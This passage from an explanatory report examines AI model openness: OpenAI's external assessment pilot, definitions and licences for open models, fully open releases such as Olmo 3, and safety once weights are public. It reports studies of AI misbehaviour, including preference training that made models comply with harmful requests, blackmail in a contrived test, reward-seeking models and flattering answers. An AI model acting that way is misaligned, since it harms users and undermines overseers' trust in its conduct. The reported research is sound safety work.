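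*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of Transluce's agreement with the company. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was one of these, so the terms would have barred Transluce from publishing any findings about it.

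Transluce will give the SSC its complete findings without redactions, and can also bring the committee any disputes over access. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement for nonprofit control. In July the committee seems to have depended on company staff to recognise a danger and report it. Transluce can now give it information that has not gone through management.

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team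 must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule could easily discourage employees from reporting problems that managers have ignored.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not decided how much access it will involve.

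## What counts as open: definitions and licences

OpenAI's embedded assessors see only what the company agrees to show them, whereas anyone can examine an openly published model without asking permission. But people use "open" for very different kinds of release, so several organisations have tried to define the word.

### Four freedoms and a file of weights

The usual test of openness, which comes from the free-software movement, is whether people are free to use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. For ordinary software, they need the source code, which is the text that programmers write, and a licence that grants these rights. Computers run a translated version that people can barely read, so the Open Source Initiative's older definition, which covers software, requires the form "in which a programmer would modify the program".

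A trained model has no exact equivalent of source code, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody writes by hand. Weights are still much more useful than a compiled program, because people can modify a model by fine-tuning it.

Studying the model is harder. Suppose a hospital finds that a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug for children. With the weights, its engineers can measure how often this error occurs and perhaps correct it by fine-tuning. But they cannot tell from the weights alone whether the model learned the dose from an outdated textbook, or what else it learned from the same book. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares source code to a complete blueprint and argues that open weights provide "only the finished artifact".

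### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a public consultation. The Open Source Initiative kept the four freedoms and listed three things a developer must release:

- Parameters: the weights and other settings, on terms that the Initiative approves. Intermediate checkpoints are only an example of what this "might include".
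- Code: everything used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved licence.
- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The data information must include a complete description of all the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that others can get publicly or from third parties, sometimes for a fee, and say where to get it.

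The definition does not require the data itself, because a developer often has the right to train on something but not to pass it on. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the examples of medical records, protected Indigenous knowledge, and works that are in the public domain in one country but not in another. It sorts training data into four classes:

| Class of data | What the developer must do |
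|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Explain where to find it, and describe it in case it disappears |
| Obtainable: other people can get it, perhaps for a fee | Explain where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, patient records | Describe it well enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure |

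The first row is stricter than the definition, which requires only a list of publicly available data and where to get it. A developer could therefore meet the definition and still leave everyone else to collect the open data themselves.

### The dispute over training data

Free-software and open-data advocates object mainly to the missing data. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for judging the openness of music generators, reports that some see the exemption as a form of "open-washing", or taking credit for openness without providing it. They argue that without the data, outsiders cannot fully reproduce a model or check that it is secure. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's description of the data. They are unlikely to find out if the developer leaves pirated books out of the description or fails to notice that someone has planted harmful examples in the data.

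The Initiative's main reply is that training data is not source code. People who modify a model rarely retrain it from scratch, and volunteers in the consultation judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a model than the data. The Initiative also argues that its software definition never required programs to be fully reproducible, and that anyone who wants a stricter standard can add one. It adds that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche of models trained only on open data, while companies with closed models could train on anything.

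This answer works well for the freedom to modify but less well for the freedom to study, for which the Open Source Initiative itself accepts that training data is important. The best example in its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) supports the critics. Researchers added new information to the training data of Ai2's Olmo model and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and the intermediate checkpoints, and the definition does not clearly require a developer to release either.

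Mozilla supports the definition partly because it avoids disqualifying a lot of otherwise open development. Mozilla has also worked with EleutherAI on best practices for open datasets. This seems a sensible way to reduce the disagreement, since the exemption matters less when more data can be shared.

### The Model Openness Framework

The Initiative's definition gives a yes-or-no answer. The Linux Foundation's framework grades releases instead. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) separates two questions that people often confuse: how much of the development process a developer has released (completeness), and whether the licences are permissive (openness). It lists 17 components and sorts them into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below:

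- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling": also the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I, "Open Science": also the training data, the code that prepared it, intermediate checkpoints and a detailed research paper.

A component counts only if it has an open licence, except for training data, which can have any licence or none. Developers classify their own models with an online tool, and other people can dispute the result, so a badge's reliability depends on whether others check it carefully.

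A model can meet the requirements of one scheme but not the other. A model trained on confidential patient records could pass the Initiative's test but could not reach Class I, because the developer cannot release the records. A Class II model could fail the Initiative's test, because Class II does not include the code that prepared the data.

Two older examples are Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023, and the first OLMo 7B, which Ai2 released two months later.

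| Component | Does the Initiative require it? | Framework class | Mixtral 8x7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | III | Released | Released |
| Model architecture | Yes | III | Released | Released |
| Technical report, test results, model description | No | III | Released | Released |
| Description of the training data | Yes, in detail | III, in summary | Almost nothing | Released |
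| Code to run the model | Yes | II | Released | Released |
| Training code | Yes | II | Withheld | Released |
| Testing code | Yes | II | Withheld | Released |
| Code that prepared the data | Yes | I | Withheld | Released |
| Training data | Not all of it | I | Withheld | Released |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not clearly | I | Withheld | Released |
| Result | | | Fails the definition; Class III at best | Meets the definition; Class I |

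The Initiative's volunteers reached the same yes-or-no results when they tested the definition on existing models. OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Mixtral, Meta's Llama 2 and two others failed. Mixtral has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, so it must have failed because of what Mistral withheld. The Initiative does not certify individual models, and it described these results as a learning exercise.

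A developer can reach the framework's Class III, labelled "Open Model", without publishing any training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives the example of a high-profile model that received this rating in January 2025. The label is therefore quite generous, and a customer who sees it could easily assume that more is available. Still, a strict assessor could deny Mixtral even Class III, because Mistral disclosed little more about the training data than that it was multilingual and came from the open web.

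The framework that Mark Surman of Mozilla helped to write is more flexible still. It treats the openness of each component as a matter of degree and deliberately sets no correct level. This is useful for describing a model but less so for a buyer or legislator who has to decide whether a model qualifies for something.

### Mozilla's count of sixteen releases

Mozilla found in its own August 2026 analysis that none of sixteen notable open releases met the definition's data requirement. It marked items in its chart of the results as "yes", "partial / gated" or "no".

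However, the chart shows the wrong test. The ten points Mozilla lists as "the OSI definition" come from the older software definition, and include free redistribution and technology-neutral licences. None of them mentions training data, so someone who repeated Mozilla's work using those points would learn a fair amount about the licences, but not whether a developer had described its data properly.

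The mistake is understandable, because the Initiative uses both definitions when it reviews licences. *For Approval* (Fontana, 2026) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which McCoy Smith explains that a licence designed for AI has to meet both the software definition and the AI one. But a developer can choose a licence that meets both definitions and still publish only the weights.

Mozilla's conclusion is probably right for the best-known models, though its chart cannot establish it. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) surveyed 68 relevant models in the spring and found that 28 were closed. Of the other 40, half had a licence the Initiative approves and half did not, and none met the AI definition. IBM came close, publishing detailed documentation of its training but not the code.

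"None" cannot apply to every open model, though. Mozilla praises Apertus, a fully open model, in the same edition. Either Apertus was not among the sixteen, or Mozilla found its data information inadequate, which would be odd after that praise.

RedMonk asks whether the definition matters if no major competitive model can satisfy it. It may not matter much to a business that wants to avoid depending on one supplier, since weights with a permissive licence are enough. It matters more to anyone who wants evidence that a model is trustworthy, because they would need the missing data information to check the developer's claims about training.

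Even the licence label can be unreliable. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,077 models on Hugging Face labelled with a common permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These licences let people do almost anything with a work as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Yet 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text in their files. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the software applications the researchers checked on GitHub.

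Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse such models may not be covered by the licence and may infringe copyright. The practical risk is probably smaller than the percentages suggest, since a developer who labelled a model "MIT" is unlikely to sue someone for relying on that label. The risk is greater where the model includes other people's work, because those people did not choose the label.

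### BLOOM and the ban on harmful uses

Some developers have used licences to try to prevent harm. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed licences with legally enforceable conditions on what people do with AI. The best-known early example is the licence for BLOOM, a large language model that BigScience, an international research collaboration, released in 2022. Anyone can download BLOOM, but its licence forbids certain uses, such as using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" (quoted in McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*).

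Licences that list forbidden uses conflict with open-source rules. The software definition forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour, and the AI definition requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose". The Initiative thought BLOOM would probably have met the AI definition with a different licence, so the list of forbidden uses was apparently the only serious obstacle. The Linux Foundation's framework also excludes such licences.

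The argument for BLOOM's approach is that developers who can foresee a harm should not give permission for it. One objection is to its wording. A journalist who uses BLOOM to help write a critical profile of a politician is arguably disparaging someone, as is a customer who uses it to write a negative restaurant review. Another is that if every developer writes its own list of banned uses, a company that combines five models has to comply with five lists, each of which may be vague in a different way.

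The Initiative treats safety as a separate discussion that includes government regulation. This separation is reasonable when laws already address a harmful use, as they do for defamation. It offers less protection when a dangerous use is new and no law covers it yet.

### Who could enforce the terms

A licence permits people to do something that the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a copyrighted work. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that model weights are probably not copyrightable, because a court could see them as purely functional. If so, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy them, and conditions on that permission lose most of their force.

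The developer could try to sue for breach of contract instead. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, which might not include someone who got the weights from a friend. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. A person harassed with BLOOM's help would be in an even worse position, since they are not a party to the agreement between the developer and the user and would have to rely on ordinary law.

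Henderson and Lemley found that model developers had suspended some accounts to enforce such terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. They point to the image generator Stable Diffusion as a perfect test case. Its terms would forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used it to make such images, yet no developer has sued them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models, but this public enforcement did not depend on the developers.

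Developers also have no account to suspend when people run a model on their own computers. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, concede that tools for tracking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". They suggest watermarks in a model's output, or fingerprints that identify the model, but these would show only where a text came from. Someone would still have to find the text, decide that it broke a clause and pay for a lawyer, which would be hard for a research collaboration like BigScience.

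Developers do not always enforce much simpler conditions either. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that Japan's Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 in March 2026 after deleting the MIT licence file. Keeping that notice is almost all the licence requires. The site reports a public backlash but no lawsuit.

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers who license certain generative systems to make customers keep a feature that marks the output as AI-made. A developer who learns that a customer has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This condition has much firmer support than BLOOM's clauses because a statute requires it, but revoking a licence does not delete anyone's copy of the weights.

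BLOOM's restrictions therefore probably affect cautious organisations most, as they may reject the model over one unclear clause. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators, rather than private companies, should decide which uses of AI to restrict, and the record so far supports them.

### What developers choose now

Most developers who choose a licence now choose a conventional open-source one. McDuff and colleagues analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in 2025, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these licensed models, 61.5% had conventional open-source licences and 12.1%, or roughly 79,000, had licences with use restrictions.

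*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) counted about 45,000 models with behavioural-use clauses in January 2024, including those under Meta's Llama 2 licence. It describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models. But another study found that their share had earlier risen above 20%, so the share seems to have fallen since, unless the two studies counted differently. Ai2 and DeepSeek both dropped use restrictions from later releases.

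Newer restrictions are more often about money. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, compares recent licences from Chinese developers. Moonshot lets people download and alter Kimi K3 and sell products built on it. But a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so a cloud company that earns $10 billion a year could need an agreement as soon as it offers K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling access to models would not.

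| Model | Terms in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Separate agreement for large companies that sell access to models |
| MiniMax M3 | $20 million revenue threshold; the earlier M2.7 banned commercial use |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Commercial restrictions on the largest model |
| Qwen 3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | MIT |

Like BLOOM's terms, these commercial terms fail the open-source test, but they are probably easier to enforce. Only a few companies are large enough to be covered, and those companies advertise which models they offer and want a good relationship with the developer. Moonshot was already discussing revenue shares of up to 30% with companies including Microsoft. The uncertainty about copyright remains, so a company with good lawyers might still ignore the terms and see whether the developer can enforce them.

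The Linux Foundation is promoting OpenMDW, a permissive licence designed specifically for models. *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* (Caldeira, 2025) explains that the licence covers every type of material in a release, so developers don't need to work out which licence suits each one. Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf on 13 August (*For Approval*, 2026). RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that 19 Nvidia models already used the licence, but that reviewers had exchanged more than 90 messages about it and its approval was uncertain. Even if the Initiative approves OpenMDW, weights released alone under it would not be open-source AI.

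### The European Union's exemption

In the European Union, the meaning of "open" also affects what the law requires. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts a developer from both duties if it meets three conditions:

- The licence is free and open-source, and lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.
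- The weights, and information about the model's architecture and use, are public.
- The model does not pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. That summary is much less detailed than the data information the Initiative's definition requires, and the exemption does not require training code. Mixtral's components could therefore be open enough for the exemption but not for the Initiative's definition. Kimi K3 would have more difficulty qualifying for the exemption, because its licence restricts some commercial uses and a model that large may well count as a systemic risk. The European Commission began enforcing its rules on 2 August 2026, so developers now have a financial reason to care which definition applies.

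## Publishing the whole development process: data, code and checkpoints

A few developers publish far more than the European exemption requires, including their training text. They hope people will trust a model more if outsiders can check how the developer made it. Someone who doubts an answer can search the training text for its source. Other researchers can rerun part of the training to see whether they get the same result. If the model misbehaves, they can test checkpoints from before and after each training stage to find which one introduced the fault.

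Ai2's Olmo 3 is an example of a model published with its data, code and checkpoints. It was released on 20 November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages below. Ai2 released checkpoints for each stage as well as the data.

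| Stage | What the model trains on | Data that Ai2 released |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text | The exact mix, the 9-trillion-token pool behind it, and a sample of 150 billion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning | The mix, a pool of about 2 trillion tokens, and a sample of 10 billion |
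| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens (smaller model) or 100 billion (larger), including many long documents | The mix and a pool of 640 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | The examples |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Every pair |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems, with rewards for good answers | The problems |

The pools let a researcher see what Ai2 left out as well as what it used. Ai2 also published its training logs and its software for cleaning data and for training and testing models. The main finished versions are Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. In December 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, after training the larger Think model for another 21 days.

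Even researchers who study only the last stage of training may need data from earlier stages. In some experiments on open-weight models, meaningless rewards improved a model's test scores as much as correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the midtraining data included the test questions. Nobody outside the company can check this if the data is secret. For Olmo, Ai2 released a set of reinforcement-learning problems without the ones that overlapped with earlier training data, so that other researchers can run a cleaner experiment.

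### Tracing an answer to its source

Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's release announcement, suggests trying the tool on a general-knowledge question.

Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and Olmo answers that it "opened to traffic in the spring of 1931", a year too early. OlmoTrace highlights that phrase, and the user opens the matching documents. If four travel sites contain the phrase, they are a likely source of the error. But the model may have learned the date from another page that worded it differently. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to correct the four pages, resume training from an earlier checkpoint and ask the question again. Ai2's release makes this test possible, though few people would run it over one wrong date.

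Matching phrases is less useful for opinions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to moral judgments by Olmo 2 in several languages and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Most of the overlap was in the reasoning around a judgment, not in the judgment itself. Ai2's tool is good at finding quotations and repeated claims, but an answer that the model has pieced together from thousands of documents won't have a single source. Ai2's claim that the tool lets people see "not only what the model is doing, but why" is therefore too strong.

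### Where social reasoning comes from

To study a broader ability, researchers can estimate how much each training document influenced the model's answers, whether or not the wording matches. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to investigate which training text helps the smaller Olmo 3 model reason about people's feelings, beliefs and intentions.

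Olmo 3's pretraining data contains about 1.26 billion documents, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. The Georgia Tech team sampled about 5.68 million of them, or 0.45%, from 576 categories, each pairing one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They estimated each category's influence on four tests covering social reasoning, scientific reasoning, social-science knowledge, and knowledge of science and mathematics.

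Social reasoning drew unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads, while the other tests drew more on technical documentation and science writing. In this respect, even social-science knowledge looked closer to scientific knowledge than to social reasoning.

The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its social-reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Matlin and colleagues call this "partial causal validation", which seems fair, because unlearning only approximates training the model without those documents.

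Outside researchers could not have done this study on a closed model, or on one with only its weights published, because measuring the influence of training documents requires access to them.

### A fault in Ai2's own preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used Ai2's open releases to find a safety problem. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from preference training before the training began.

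The researchers began with a model that had completed only the supervised stage of training. They used software that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and compared the concepts in the preferred answers with those in the rejected ones. They predicted that further training would strengthen the concepts that were more common in the preferred answers, then ran the training to test this.

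The predictions matched the actual changes with an R² of 0.9 for patterns across the whole dataset (1 would be a perfect fit) and 0.58 for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt. Some of these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, so they had little effect on the model.

The comparison showed that in some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. Preference training on this data improved general performance but also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. This happened in two Olmo models and two of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. A separate study, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, also found that Olmo became less safe after preference training.

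Ai2 gives the example of requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. The method also revealed effects that nobody would have thought to test for, such as preference training making Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

Checkpoints had already helped Goodfire find a similar fault in Olmo 2. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes prompts that combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction. The model refused these prompts after supervised fine-tuning but complied after preference training, so preference training must have introduced the fault.

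Less of this work required full publication than Ai2's account implies. Bhalla and colleagues ran many of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, although Meta withholds that model's training data. They could do so because they trained it themselves on Ai2's fine-tuning and preference data, and they did not need the trillions of tokens from pretraining. A company could therefore support this kind of audit by publishing much less than Ai2 does, but it would have to include the data that shaped its own finished model. Goodfire's work on Llama, for example, does not reveal what is in Meta's preference data.

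### Finding the cause does not always provide the cure

Bhalla and colleagues changed the reward so that the model gained less from the unwanted behaviour. For the harmful requests, this worked more consistently than deleting the bad examples and training again. It was the only approach that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

They had less success with four narrower faults, including flattery in answers about physics. Their best fixes reduced these faults on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for made-up web links in answers on sensitive subjects. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction didn't stop preference training from encouraging it. The researchers then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the data for the supervised stage.

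Other work on Olmo has reached similar conclusions. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that many behaviours, with the main exception of refusal, came back even when the model trained only on narrow slices of the data, such as coding examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, compared Olmo's training with that of Gemini, Google's closed model. One of the behaviours they studied was blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not.

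These results weaken the simplest argument for publishing data, that people will find the bad text and remove it. They also provide a different good argument for openness, because researchers learned from an open model that an obvious safety measure often fails. Engels and Nanda study Gemini from inside Google DeepMind, yet they still found Olmo useful.

Openness also lets people check whether a result holds in other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of models that learn to pursue whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task. Olmo 3 was suitable because Ai2 had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the original study, but it suggests the effect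 may not be universal.

### From Pythia to Olmicro

EleutherAI built its Pythia models mainly for research on how models change during training. It released them in 2023 in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. It trained them all on text in the same order, so a researcher can work out which text a model had been trained on by any given checkpoint. Researchers have used Pythia to study how models memorise text and when new abilities appear.

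Pythia is now badly out of date. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that Pythia's largest model does about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Findings about a model this weak may not apply to the ones people use today.

Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is meant to replace it. Ai2 trained all five Olmicro models with the same recipe and published 1,707 checkpoints. The models can take in up to 64,000 tokens. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which a well-funded university laboratory might afford. Pretraining the largest takes about a week on 16 of these machines.

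The largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's benchmark suite, almost the same as the slightly larger SmolLM3 3B (56.7), which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 also used the four smaller models to predict the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging for researchers who want to test ideas with little compute, but the largest model is only about twice the size of the next one, so the result is not much evidence about models a thousand times larger. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that newer models such as Qwen3.5 score higher on long texts.

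Olmicro was the first of four releases that Ai2 planned for the week. On 1 December, Ai2 published DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion weights, along with its code and data. Ai2 says in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* that the agent was trained entirely in simulated search environments, which other researchers can generate and own. According to Ai2, the series also covers web navigation and a model that works with images and text.

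### Copyright and privacy

Publishing training data gives evidence to people who might sue the developer. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Anyone can search a published dataset for a particular book, but an author who suspects a closed developer of using it may need a court order to find out.

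The data also makes it easier to test whether a model has memorised something. In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026, *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*). *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation of 200 books. The results varied enormously between models and books, but in extreme cases a model had memorised an entire book.

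Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can easily extract the work from it. That rule would help most developers but would not protect a published dataset, which contains the text in plain form. Ai2 says it does not collect content, including paywalled content, from sites that explicitly disallow collection. It adds no licence restrictions of its own to its datasets, but it cannot waive the rights of the people who wrote the text.

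In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners tried to avoid the problem by releasing the Common Pile, a dataset of 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences. They tested it by training two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, both from 2023. This shows that a developer can train a useful model without unlicensed text, but neither model was competitive in 2025. The supply of usable text is limited because most recent books and journalism are not openly licensed.

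The Swiss team behind Apertus released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained the models on up to 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. It used ordinary web text but respected publishers' opt-outs. If a site had told AI crawlers to stay away, the team also removed pages that crawlers had collected before the site opted out.

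The Swiss team also changed the training method to limit memorisation. Normally, a model is trained to predict every token in a passage. The team left a small share of tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model was never trained to predict the complete passage. This makes it harder for the model to reproduce a text word for word, though it can still learn the facts the text contains.

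Privacy is harder to protect by licensing, because an openly licensed page can still contain somebody's home address. If the person complains, Ai2 can delete the page from its own copy of the data but not from other people's copies, just as it can't recall published weights. The Swiss team replaced email addresses and bank account numbers in its data before training. It also advised users to check every six months for a filter that would remove personal details from the model's output at people's request, but this protection depends on every user installing the filter.

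### How far behind are fully open models?

Olmo 3's larger Think model took about 56 days to train and evaluate on 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. This covers applying a finished recipe, and doesn't include substantial new research or the later training for Olmo 3.1.

The results were good relative to the cost. The table gives scores from Ai2's own tests. K2-V2 is a fully open model from the LLM360 project, and the two Qwen models are open-weight models from Alibaba.

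| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 79.2 | 9.0 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
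| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 67.4 |

Olmo was close to the Qwen models in mathematics and clearly behind in science. Apertus did far worse, but these tests favour models that write out long chains of reasoning, and they don't measure how well Apertus handles hundreds of languages.

Ai2's test results may also slightly overstate Olmo's abilities. Ai2 held back four benchmarks until its base models (the versions before fine-tuning) were finished, and the larger one scored below the older Qwen 2.5 32B on all four. Olmo was less than 3 points behind Qwen on the mathematics tests Ai2 had used during development, but 11 points behind on the mathematics test Ai2 had held back. Ai2 may have tuned Olmo to the tests it used during development, or the held-back test may suit Qwen better.

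Qwen 3 trained on about six times as many tokens, which could explain much of the performance gap. Publishing the training data probably contributes too, because it rules out text that a developer is allowed to train on but not to share.

The gap has almost certainly widened since then, because Olmo 3.1 is a year old and the language models in Ai2's latest series are much smaller. A Hugging Face report from autumn 2026, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, puts open models only two to five months behind the best closed ones, but that figure describes leading open-weight models, such as the recent Chinese ones.

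Competitive performance matters for research as well as for customers. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from inside the Olmo team, argues that fully open models must be competitive, not just copies of what others released 6 to 12 months earlier. If they fall too far behind, scientists will have excellent access to models that no longer behave like the ones in wide use.

### Inspectable, inspected and safe

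Ai2 made it possible to inspect Olmo by publishing everything, but that doesn't mean anyone has inspected a particular part of it. A person looking at one pretraining document every second would need about 40 years to see them all. Software can search much faster, but somebody has to decide what to search for, which is why Goodfire's method of finding unexpected patterns is valuable.

The preference data had been public for about seven months when Bhalla and colleagues reported in June 2026 that some of its examples encouraged harmful answers. During that time, anyone could have found those examples or trained a new model on them. Ai2 had the same data before the release and still published the model.

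The partial fixes show that inspection doesn't make a model safe either. Fully open models also don't do consistently better or worse on safety tests. When Ai2 compared five small models, its own Olmo 3 Instruct scored highest, at 87.3, and Apertus, the only other fully open one, scored lowest, at 72.2. In a separate comparison, Ai2's larger Think model scored 68.8, about the same as Qwen 3 32B and well below Qwen 3 VL's 82.7. These scores predate Goodfire's audit and cover only the dangers that Ai2 thought to test for.

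## Safety when anyone can download the model

Ai2 can remove the harmful examples from its preference data and train a better Olmo, but people who have already downloaded Olmo 3 can keep using it. The same is true of any open-weight model, so its developer has to fix safety problems before release or leave other people to deal with them.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can correct or withdraw it for everyone, monitor requests for signs that somebody is planning an attack, and suspend the account of anyone who misuses it. A developer who publishes the weights can't do any of this for copies that run on other people's computers.

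Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives much the same list as his reason for worrying about powerful open models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters see the loss of control as the models' main strength, because no single company can decide who uses them or how. Licence terms restore little control, since hardly anyone enforces them.

In practice, cloud companies have some control over how people use large open models after release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, which is too large for an ordinary laptop. Most users will pay a cloud company to run it, and that company can monitor and refuse customers. However, Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that other open models are small enough for a personal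 device. An attacker with some money can also rent powerful machines and run a model on them privately.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

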